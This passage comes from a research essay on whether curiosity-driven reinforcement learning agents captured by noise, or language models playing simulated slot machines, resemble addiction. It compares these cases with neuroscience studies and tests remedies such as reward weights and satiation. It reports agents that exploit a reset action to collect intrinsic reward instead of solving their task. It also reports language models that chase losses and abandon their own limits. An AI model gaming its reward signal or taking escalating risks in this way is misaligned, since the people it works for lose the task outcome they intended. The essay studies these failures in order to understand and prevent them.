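| Strong drug | 20 | 120 | 8 squares |

The agents in the baseline condition scored highest. In the other two conditions, agents ate slightly more of the drug than of the seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have learned a mediocre strategy that more exploration would have improved.

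The lower scores don't show that the drug's reward harmed the agents. In the baseline condition, the drug gave no reward, but it also didn't make the snake longer, so the game was easier. A fairer comparison would have included a drug that made the snake grow but gave no reward.

The researchers also derived a condition that would guarantee addictive behaviour:

(k − 1) / γ > n² − L

where k is the size of the drug reward relative to a seed, γ is the discount factor, n is the width of the grid and L is the snake's starting length. On their grid, the right-hand side is 64 − 4 = 60. They report that the strong drug met the condition, but with k = 6 and γ = 0.9, the left-hand side is only about 5.6. Meeting it would take a drug reward more than 55 times that of a seed. Their second condition requires the growth in squares to be larger than k, so a single dose would almost fill the board.

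More fundamentally, the drug in this experiment is just a large reward with a delayed cost. The experiment leaves out the drug signal in Redish's model, which learning can't cancel. The agent also discounts later rewards, while the score counts them in full, so an agent could choose well by its own discounted reward and still score badly. The experiment therefore shows only that the reward was badly set. To show more, the researchers could have added Redish's signal and checked whether agents kept choosing the drug when it lowered their discounted reward.

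### Comparing the signs of addiction

The table compares people with addictions, Redish's basic model and an agent that noise has captured.

| Sign | People with addictions | Redish's simulated user | Agent captured by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence at a cost | Common | Yes, at growing cost | Up to a fixed cost |
| Wanting without liking | In some cases | Yes, in the sense that value outgrows reward | No |
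| Tolerance | Common with drugs | Not included | No |
| Withdrawal | Common with drugs | Not included | No |
| Conflict with one's own aims | Common | Possible | No |
| Individual differences | Large | Only if settings differ | Mostly chance |

**Persistence despite penalties.** People with addictions do cut back as prices rise, but they start only at much higher prices than other users. In Redish's simulations, raising the penalty by 0.1 reduced the number of times a natural reward was chosen by about 15%, and the drug by about 8%. An agent that earns 0.25 per look from a pixel, with nothing to gain or lose elsewhere, leaves once the penalty per look exceeds 0.25, and that threshold stays the same however long it has been watching.

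Pursuing something despite great sacrifice or harm doesn't prove addiction. As Redish notes, people would give up almost anything for oxygen, and the poet Osip Mandelstam kept writing after Stalin sent him to the gulag for it.

Berridge and Robinson separated wanting a reward from liking it by changing brain signals in rats. Changing dopamine altered how much the rats sought a reward but not their facial expressions of pleasure, whereas changing opioid signals did alter those expressions. According to their theory of incentive sensitisation, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more reactive, so cues can trigger drug seeking even when the person no longer enjoys the drug much. Bode and colleagues add that cues can influence actions without conscious craving, and that people can crave something without acting on it.

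In Redish's model, the value learned for a drug can reach 3.41 while its ordinary reward stays at 1. An agent captured by noise has no such gap, because the value it learns for the noise matches the reward it gets. It may learn to approach a door that leads to a noisy TV, but only because the TV will deliver that reward.

**Tolerance and withdrawal.** The body becomes less sensitive to a drug with repeated use, so a user needs more of it for the same effect and feels worse without it. Rescaling an agent's intrinsic reward can resemble tolerance in that more noise reduces the reward for each unit of error, but it reduces the reward for everything else equally and doesn't make the agent need more noise. An agent taken away from its TV loses the reward but is no worse off than before it found the TV.

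The absence of tolerance and withdrawal in a captured agent doesn't settle whether it is addicted. Redish's basic model also leaves them out, and neither appears in Manuali's list of signs, which is loose enough that a captured agent would arguably qualify.

Addiction can conflict with a person's own aims, and many people with addictions say they want to stop. One explanation is that a reward's value falls fastest over the first short delay. This kind of discounting may also explain the monkeys' preference for variable schedules. Suppose someone can have a reward of 50 on one day or 100 five days later, and that value equals amount / (1 + 0.5 × days of delay). Ten days before the smaller reward is available, the larger one is worth 11.8 and the smaller one 8.3, so the person sincerely plans to wait. When the smaller reward becomes available, it is worth 50 and the larger one only 28.6, so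 the person takes the smaller one.

Most reinforcement learning agents discount future rewards by the same factor at every step, so their preferences don't reverse like this. An agent that prefers the TV today also plans to prefer it tomorrow. Unlike the smartphone users who set limits for themselves, it would not accept a limit on its viewing. The conflict is between the agent and its designer. People may also have several decision systems that value the same thing differently. Redish describes rats that worked harder for cocaine than for saccharin when each was offered alone, but reliably chose saccharin when offered a choice between them.

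**Individual differences.** In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, mice took cocaine for 12 days, after which every third injection came with a shock. Eight mice kept taking it as before and 27 cut back. Mice can also divide this way without the drug. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* reports both responses in mice that poked their noses into a hole to trigger a laser that stimulated their dopamine neurons.

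Direct stimulation doesn't always produce lasting persistence, though. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* (Ilango, Kesner and colleagues, 2014), mice pressed a lever quickly and steadily for stimulation but soon pressed less when it stopped. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013), mice adjusted their pressing when each stimulation required a different number of presses, as if to keep the rate of stimulation steady.

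Copies of a curiosity agent usually share one reward formula, so they differ mainly because of chance events in training. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, every agent rewarded for raw error ended up in the noise.

### Novelty preference and gambling disorder

If capture by noise were a good model of addiction, people and animals more drawn to novelty or uncertainty should be more vulnerable to addiction. Evidence from rats supports this in part. In *High-Novelty-Preference Rats Are Predisposed to Compulsive Cocaine Self-Administration*, Belin and colleagues (2011) measured novelty seeking in two ways before the rats had any cocaine, by how much each rat moved around in a new place and by how strongly it preferred a new place to a familiar one.

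After about 60 days of cocaine, the researchers scored each rat on three signs of addiction: seeking the drug when it was unavailable, working hard for it, and taking it despite punishment. Rats that preferred new places scored higher than rats that didn't. Rats that moved around more in a new place were not more prone to compulsive use, although Bode and colleagues describe such movement as a known predictor of vulnerability to addiction.

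Belin's result suggests that novelty preference is linked to later compulsion. It doesn't show that novelty itself was addictive, because the rats became compulsive about cocaine, which had long been familiar to them. A third factor, such as a difference in the dopamine system, could cause both.

Evidence from people with gambling problems points the other way. Wiehler, Chakroun and Peters (2021), in *Attenuated Directed Exploration during Reinforcement Learning in Gambling Disorder*, compared 23 male gamblers with 23 other men. The participants chose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs slowly changed. The gamblers did less directed exploration, which means choosing an option because you are uncertain about it and could learn more. They made random choices and repeated their earlier choices about as often as the other men.

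This counts against the simplest version of the analogy, in which gamblers find uncertainty too rewarding. The result fits a person who neglects to find out about alternatives better than one whose curiosity is out of control. However, the sample was small, and the experiment can't show whether reduced exploration came before or after the gambling. It also measured attraction to uncertainty that a further choice could reduce. Nothing can reduce the uncertainty of a noisy TV, and someone who cares little about information might still enjoy watching it.

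### Language models playing a slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a simulated slot machine. Each game began with $100. A bet had a 30% chance of returning three times the stake, so the average loss was 10% of each bet. The models could stop at any time, and when they were given the odds, the best choice was to stop immediately.

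In half the games, every bet was $10. In the other half, the model chose an amount from $5 to $100 for each bet. Depending on the model, between 0% and 3.1% of games with fixed bets ended in bankruptcy, compared with between 5% and 72% of games with chosen bets. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, had the largest increase, from 0.4% to 72.3%.

Larger bets explain some of this, so Lee and colleagues set the same maximum bet for both conditions. In the fixed condition, the model had to bet the maximum every time. In the other, it could bet any amount up to the maximum. Averaged over three models, bankruptcy rates were still 7 to 45 percentage points higher when the model could choose. The researchers then gave LLaMA one additional freedom at a time.

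| Betting rule for LLaMA-3.1-8B | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% |
| The model picks one bet size, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks again each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model picks again each round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Being able to change the bet after a loss accounted for most of the difference. Some of the gap may come from the rules, because a player who loses $70 of the first $100 can't afford another $70 bet. In a related comparison, the player also never bet in many of the fixed-stake games.

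In a separate task, the models chose between a safe exit and three gambles that lost money on average. Asking a model to set its own profit goal raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while telling it to maximise its reward made no clear difference. Models asked to set a goal raised their target during almost half the games, compared with 11% to 17% otherwise.

This behaviour could be called addiction because it matches several signs that clinicians look for in gamblers, including chasing losses, betting without control and abandoning limits. It also appeared in more than one game. In two open models, the researchers could predict risky bets from activity inside the network, and adding a pattern taken from the model's own high-bet rounds changed the size of its bets. The risk-taking therefore has some basis in how the model makes decisions, not just in the words it produces.

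Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for the pattern of behaviour and make no claim about craving, withdrawal or suffering. Caution is also warranted because each game started afresh, so the experiment doesn't show gambling becoming more compulsive with exposure, which is central to Redish's model. Bankruptcy ended a simulation but had no consequences for the model being tested outside it. An explicit instruction to maximise expected value also narrowed the gap between fixed and chosen bets, and few people with a gambling disorder would recover that easily.

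The models might also be imitating stories about gamblers in their training data. Lee and colleagues tested a related possibility, that the models copy betting patterns from the prompt, by showing them an example game in which the player raised the bets. This increased bankruptcy in only one of six comparisons, so copying from the prompt explains little. The test does not show whether the models learned the pattern from their training data.

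*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) makes imitation more plausible. GPT-4.1 played simulated slot machines in the role of people in different economic circumstances. The assigned role strongly affected how long it played and how much risk it took, while its beliefs changed little as results came in. The emotions it described often had no clear connection with its bets. This looks more like acting out a character than the behavior of a learner whose values have grown too large.

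The models Lee and colleagues tested are also older and mostly much smaller than the best models of late 2026, so the bankruptcy rates are a poor guide to current systems. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when resources were short or overall risk was high, some models reduced their risk-taking broadly, some did so selectively, and some hardly changed.

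None of this is evidence of capture by noise, because the researchers did not reward the models for surprise, and the machine offered simulated money, not just unpredictable pictures. If the models have a problem, it is in how they respond to losses and goals.

### Which account fits better

The best argument for the analogy is that both problems involve a signal that usually marks something worth pursuing but can occur without it. Heroin activates opioid receptors that evolved to respond to other substances, and static produces prediction error that designers intended to reward other stimuli. Redish argues that addiction is a symptom with many possible causes, each a failure in some part of decision-making. On that view, capture by noise could be another such failure, even though it lacks features that other addictions have.

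The best argument against calling capture by noise an addiction is how the agent behaves once captured. It values the noise correctly by the standard of its own reward, and it gives the noise up when the drawbacks are too great. Its attachment doesn't grow, and it has no wish to stop. Calling the agent addicted would therefore hide the difference between pursuing a badly chosen reward and failing to pursue one's own rewards.

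Even a close match with Redish's equations might not show that capture by noise is a form of addiction. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* argues that models based on dopamine and reward learning neglect people's social and psychological circumstances and predict relapse and recovery poorly. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* reports that rats and people judge heroin and cocaine very differently depending on the setting, which is hard to explain with a single dopamine mechanism.

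On present evidence, capture by noise resembles the way some addictions may start more than the way they develop. Several experiments could test this:

- **Raise the price after different amounts of exposure.** Researchers could let agents watch noise for 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps and then charge more and more for each look. If capture is a stable preference, the price at which they leave should not change. If it works like Redish's drug, that price should rise with exposure. People could take the same test in the picture environment, paying for each click and rating how much they enjoy it. A rising price with falling enjoyment would suggest wanting without liking.
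- **Separate random rewards from random pictures.** Manuali argues that uncertainty about rewards is addictive, but not uncertainty as such. People with and without gambling disorder could choose between random pictures and a pattern they can learn, first without money and then with money attached to the random pictures. If the gamblers spend more time on the random pictures only when money is involved, noise by itself is a poor model of their problem.
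- **Look for blocking in curiosity agents.** A cue could announce the noise, and a second cue could then join it. A standard controller should learn little about the second cue, because it already predicts the reward. One with Redish's drug signal should keep learning.
- **Change the story and the history for language models.** Researchers could present the same odds as an unfamiliar task without the language of betting, and let the model set a binding limit before it starts. They could also train copies on different amounts of simulated gambling. If the risky behaviour disappears with the gambling language, imitation is the likelier explanation. If it survives the change and grows with training, even when it lowers the reward the model was trained to pursue, the comparison with addiction would become much stronger.

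## Whether satiation, task rewards and goals prevent capture

If an agent stays with noise because its total reward favours noise, the designer could keep the intrinsic reward for curiosity but change how much it counts, most simply by giving it a small weight β. This protects an agent that already knows where to find task reward but does little for one that has never found any.

### A small or shrinking weight

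Designers often settle on very small weights. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) describes a search for the best weight in Minigrid, a family of simple grid worlds, and Crafter, a survival game. The best weights were between 0.001 and 0.005, though each candidate had only one training run.

Suppose an agent can watch the random pixel forever, earning an intrinsic reward of 0.25 per look, or leave to search for an exit that gives a task reward of 1 and ends the run. There are no other rewards, and the discount factor is 0.99.

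| β | Value of watching the pixel for ever | Leaves for a known exit up to | Searches for an unknown exit if that succeeds at least once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.125 | 206 steps away | about 700 steps |
| 0.0025 | 0.0625 | 275 steps away | about 1,500 steps |
| 0.001 | 0.025 | 367 steps away | about 3,900 steps |

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, someone choosing at random would have needed about 10,000 actions to reach the goal. If the exit were that hard to find, the agent would do better watching the pixel than searching, whichever of the three weights it used. Searching would be worthwhile only if β were below about 0.0004.

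The last column is also too favorable to the agent, because it assumes that the agent has an accurate estimate of how often searching succeeds. An agent that has never reached the exit has not learned that the exit is rewarding, so its estimated value for the pixel is higher at any β above zero. Halving β halves every reward the agent has received and leaves their order unchanged. Many training methods also rescale the learning signal to a standard spread, which largely cancels the effect of a smaller β while intrinsic reward is the only reward. An agent that has never reached the exit therefore escapes only if its random actions take it there.

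Designers can also start with a larger β and shrink it during training. Once β reaches zero, the agent gets no intrinsic reward from noise or from exploring, so it must have found the task reward by then. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) shows that a suitable rate of decay can be hard to find. In a maze of twelve rooms, the intrinsic reward at one rate sometimes faded before the agent had found any goal. At half that rate, it stayed large enough to distract the agent late in training.

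In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) tested weights on the intrinsic reward from 0.01 to 100 in a corridor with the goal halfway along. Exploring meant walking past the goal, while earning more task reward meant staying there. Agents learned nothing useful at very small or very large weights. The researchers then trained one policy to explore using both rewards and a second to learn from task reward alone, using the data the first collected. This method was less sensitive to the weight, but it would not help if noise captured the exploring policy, because the second policy would have little except noise to learn from.

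### Weights that adjust themselves

In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) automatically adjust the weight of curiosity relative to task reward. They train one policy on task reward alone and another on task reward plus a curiosity reward. If the second policy earns less task reward than the first, the method gives task reward more weight. Curiosity greatly improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge and lowered them in James Bond, and the adjusted agent matched the better approach in each game. But if neither policy has found any task reward, the difference between them is zero and the weight doesn't change.

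An experiment in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) showed this limit. They trained a small network to choose a separate β for each state, giving curiosity more weight where it tended to precede task reward. In two tasks with doors, β fell towards its minimum as the agent learned. In a large empty room, where task reward was almost always zero, β barely moved from its starting value, so the method worked like a fixed weight. None of their five tasks included a noisy TV.

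Another approach gives the agent intrinsic reward and later deducts it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proves that, in tasks that end, doing so can leave the best policies for the task unchanged. The agent would then get no net intrinsic reward from watching a TV, but also none from exploring. The deduction must be larger than the original reward to offset discounting. At a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a reward of 0.25 received 1,000 steps before the end takes a deduction of about 5,800.

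This may be one reason such methods do poorly in long games. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested subtracting the intrinsic reward at the end, subtracting it after a delay, and shrinking its weight to zero. None of these beat plain random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge. Their own method, which changes the intrinsic reward only where it would alter which action is best for the task, did. But it relies on estimates of each action's task value, and before the first task reward those estimates don't favor leaving a TV.

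### Rewards that stop once a need is met

Food is much more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one. Similarly, an agent receives a satiating reward for reducing a need, so the reward stops when the need reaches zero. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026), Metoyer tested whether this limit is enough to keep an agent on its task.

His agents had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly up to a maximum of 1. The reward at each step was

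intrinsic reward = sum of squared needs before the step − sum of squared needs after it

Picking up a key reduces the second need from 0.5 to zero, which gives a reward of 0.25. A new view reduces the first need from 0.5 to 0.4, which gives 0.09. The agent loses reward when a need grows. Over a whole episode, the intermediate gains and losses cancel, so the total reward is the sum of the squared needs at the start minus the sum at the end. The agent can therefore never receive more than 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, whereas the random pixel would give 0.25 at every look, without limit.

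Metoyer used two Minigrid tasks. In DoorKey, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it had to use a key to get to a ball within 270 steps. He then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero and did nothing else.

With the reset action, 2 of 80 training runs solved DoorKey, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, none of the 20 runs with the reset action succeeded, while all 20 without it did.

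The agents in DoorKey kept their needs low, with the sum of squares averaging between 0.02 and 0.04, down from 0.75 at the start. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six, and their episodes usually ran almost to the time limit. Yet they did not take the reset action obsessively. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would take it on 14% of steps. When needs grew slowly, these agents took it on 6% or 10% of steps, depending on a training setting, and when needs grew faster, on 27% or 19%. Their other choices were also close to random.

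The reward did not favour this behaviour. Metoyer calculated that, on each of 200 layouts, some route to the goal would have earned a total of at least 1.46, whereas the agents earned about 0.7. The best route he found on each layout included only one or two resets. He calculated these routes with full knowledge of the layout, while the agents saw only a small area around them. However, agents with the same limited view and no reset action usually solved the task.

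An agent that loses total reward in this way meets part of the earlier test for compulsion. But most of these agents had never learned the better option. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal but ended in failure, only seven had clearly begun to learn the task before getting worse. Metoyer suggests, though he did not test this, that nearly random behaviour already satisfied the needs, so the frequent small rewards from resetting drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

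### What restored the task

Metoyer tried several changes in DoorKey with slowly growing needs. The table shows the results of 20 runs for each.

| Change | Runs that solved the task | Steps spent pressing reset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6.1% |
| Price of 0.01 per press | 3 | 4.3% |
| Price of 0.1 per press | 20 | 1.0% |
| Price of 1 per press | 20 | 0% |
| Learning signal not rescaled | 0 | 9.6% |
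| Reset action removed | 20 | – |

A penalty of 0.1 per press may have worked because needs take time to grow back. If nothing else reduces them, a press ten steps after the last one earns a reward of about 0.012, which is more than a penalty of 0.01 but less than one of 0.1. Before training, Metoyer recorded his prediction that agents would keep pressing at 0.1 and that only about three runs would succeed. Recording it in advance makes the result more convincing, although it comes from one task and one learning method.

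Satiation also failed in some runs that had no reset action. In DoorKey, agents whose needs grew quickly kept dropping the key and picking it up again. No run ended this way when needs grew by 1/80 per step or less, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. In KeyCorridor, similar repetition appeared early in training and then almost disappeared.

Metoyer did not include a noisy TV, but the results for the agents with the key suggest how an agent might respond to one. Static would keep supplying new views, so it would satisfy the first need while the other two grew to their maximum of 1. A long episode at the TV would earn about 0.75 − 2 = −1.25, so the agent should leave. The agents with the key were in a similar position, with one need satisfied and the other two near their maximum, and they carried on despite losing between 1.27 and 1.54 of intrinsic reward per episode.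 Limiting the reward therefore removes the incentive to stay but doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to leave.

### Exploration directed by a goal

An agent may not need a novelty reward if it is given a goal. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* examines SGCRL, which receives a description of one goal state and no reward. SGCRL represents each state as a list of numbers and learns to give similar lists to states that tend to follow one another. It chooses actions that lead towards states whose lists resemble the goal's.

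At first almost every state resembles the goal. As the agent visits states without finding the goal, they come to resemble it less, and the agent looks elsewhere. Once the agent reaches the goal, the states along the successful path come to resemble the goal more, so the agent can find its way back. Like a visit count, this measure of resemblance makes familiar states less attractive, but it doesn't make a state attractive just because it is unpredictable.

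In the earlier comparison between SGCRL and an agent using random network distillation, a number in the agent's observation changed at random at every step in one of four rooms. The agent using random network distillation received a task reward with a weight of 2 and a novelty reward with a weight of 1. After finding the goal, it still spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as SGCRL did. But its success rate, which was 90% without noise, fell by only about 11%, while SGCRL's, which was 98%, fell by about 8%.

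Most of that loss may be unrelated to attraction to noise. SGCRL lost almost as much without lingering in the room, perhaps because the random number made the maze harder to learn. Only the three-point difference between the agents' losses could reflect the extra time in the room, and with as few as five runs per agent, it might be chance. The researchers also report that the novelty-seeking agent covered 91% of the possible combinations of position and random number, compared with 36% for SGCRL. But the number changes by itself, so an agent can increase its coverage just by standing in the room.

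Time near noise is therefore a poor measure of harm. If an episode allows 50 steps and the goal takes 20, an agent can waste 30 steps and still succeed every time. The same delay would matter if the episode were shorter or each step reduced the agent's reward. Some of Metoyer's agents used the reset action on only 6% of steps but almost never solved the task. A better measure is how much task reward the agent loses when researchers add the noise, compared with an agent that has no reason to seek it. The hours a person spends on an app are a poor measure of harm for the same reason.

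Goals can also cause problems. When the researchers gave SGCRL a goal that did not exist, it explored the whole maze and then wandered at random. A version given a new random goal each episode often got trapped in small areas. The researchers also altered the representation of one patch of the maze to match the goal's, and the agent kept making detours there even when it went on to reach the real goal. An agent like this might ignore static but still get stuck on something that resembles its goal, much as people searched a random region for longer when they hoped for a better reward.

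### Measures for people and their counterparts in agents

Several measures that reduced use in people have a rough counterpart in agents, but researchers have tested only some of these.

| Measure for people | Counterpart in agents | Evidence in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Paying people to use an app less | A price for each use of the distraction | Restored the task in DoorKey at 0.1 or more per press |
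| Turning off autoplay | Removing the distracting action | Worked for the reset action; in 3D mazes without the gadget, agents still explored poorly |
| A maximum bet | A smaller β or a ceiling on intrinsic reward | A smaller β helps if task reward is within reach; the ceiling did not prevent failure |
| Daily limits that people set themselves | Letting the agent choose a binding limit | Only a proposal |

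In the human experiment, people continued to use the apps less after the payments ended. Metoyer kept the penalty for pressing reset in place throughout training, so the test couldn't show whether its effect on agents would also last. Researchers could remove the penalty once an agent had learned the task and see whether the agent went back to pressing reset.

Forced breaks, which have had mixed results in gamblers, would also be easy to test by switching the TV off for part of each episode. An agent rewarded for prediction error would find the noise just as rewarding after a break, so it should return to the TV unless it had found something better. The break would therefore need to be long enough for the agent to reach the task reward, probably several times. Metoyer tried something similar with the agents that kept picking up the key, starting them in the same room as the goal early in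 training. Ten of 20 runs still ended in repetition, compared with nine of 20 without this help.
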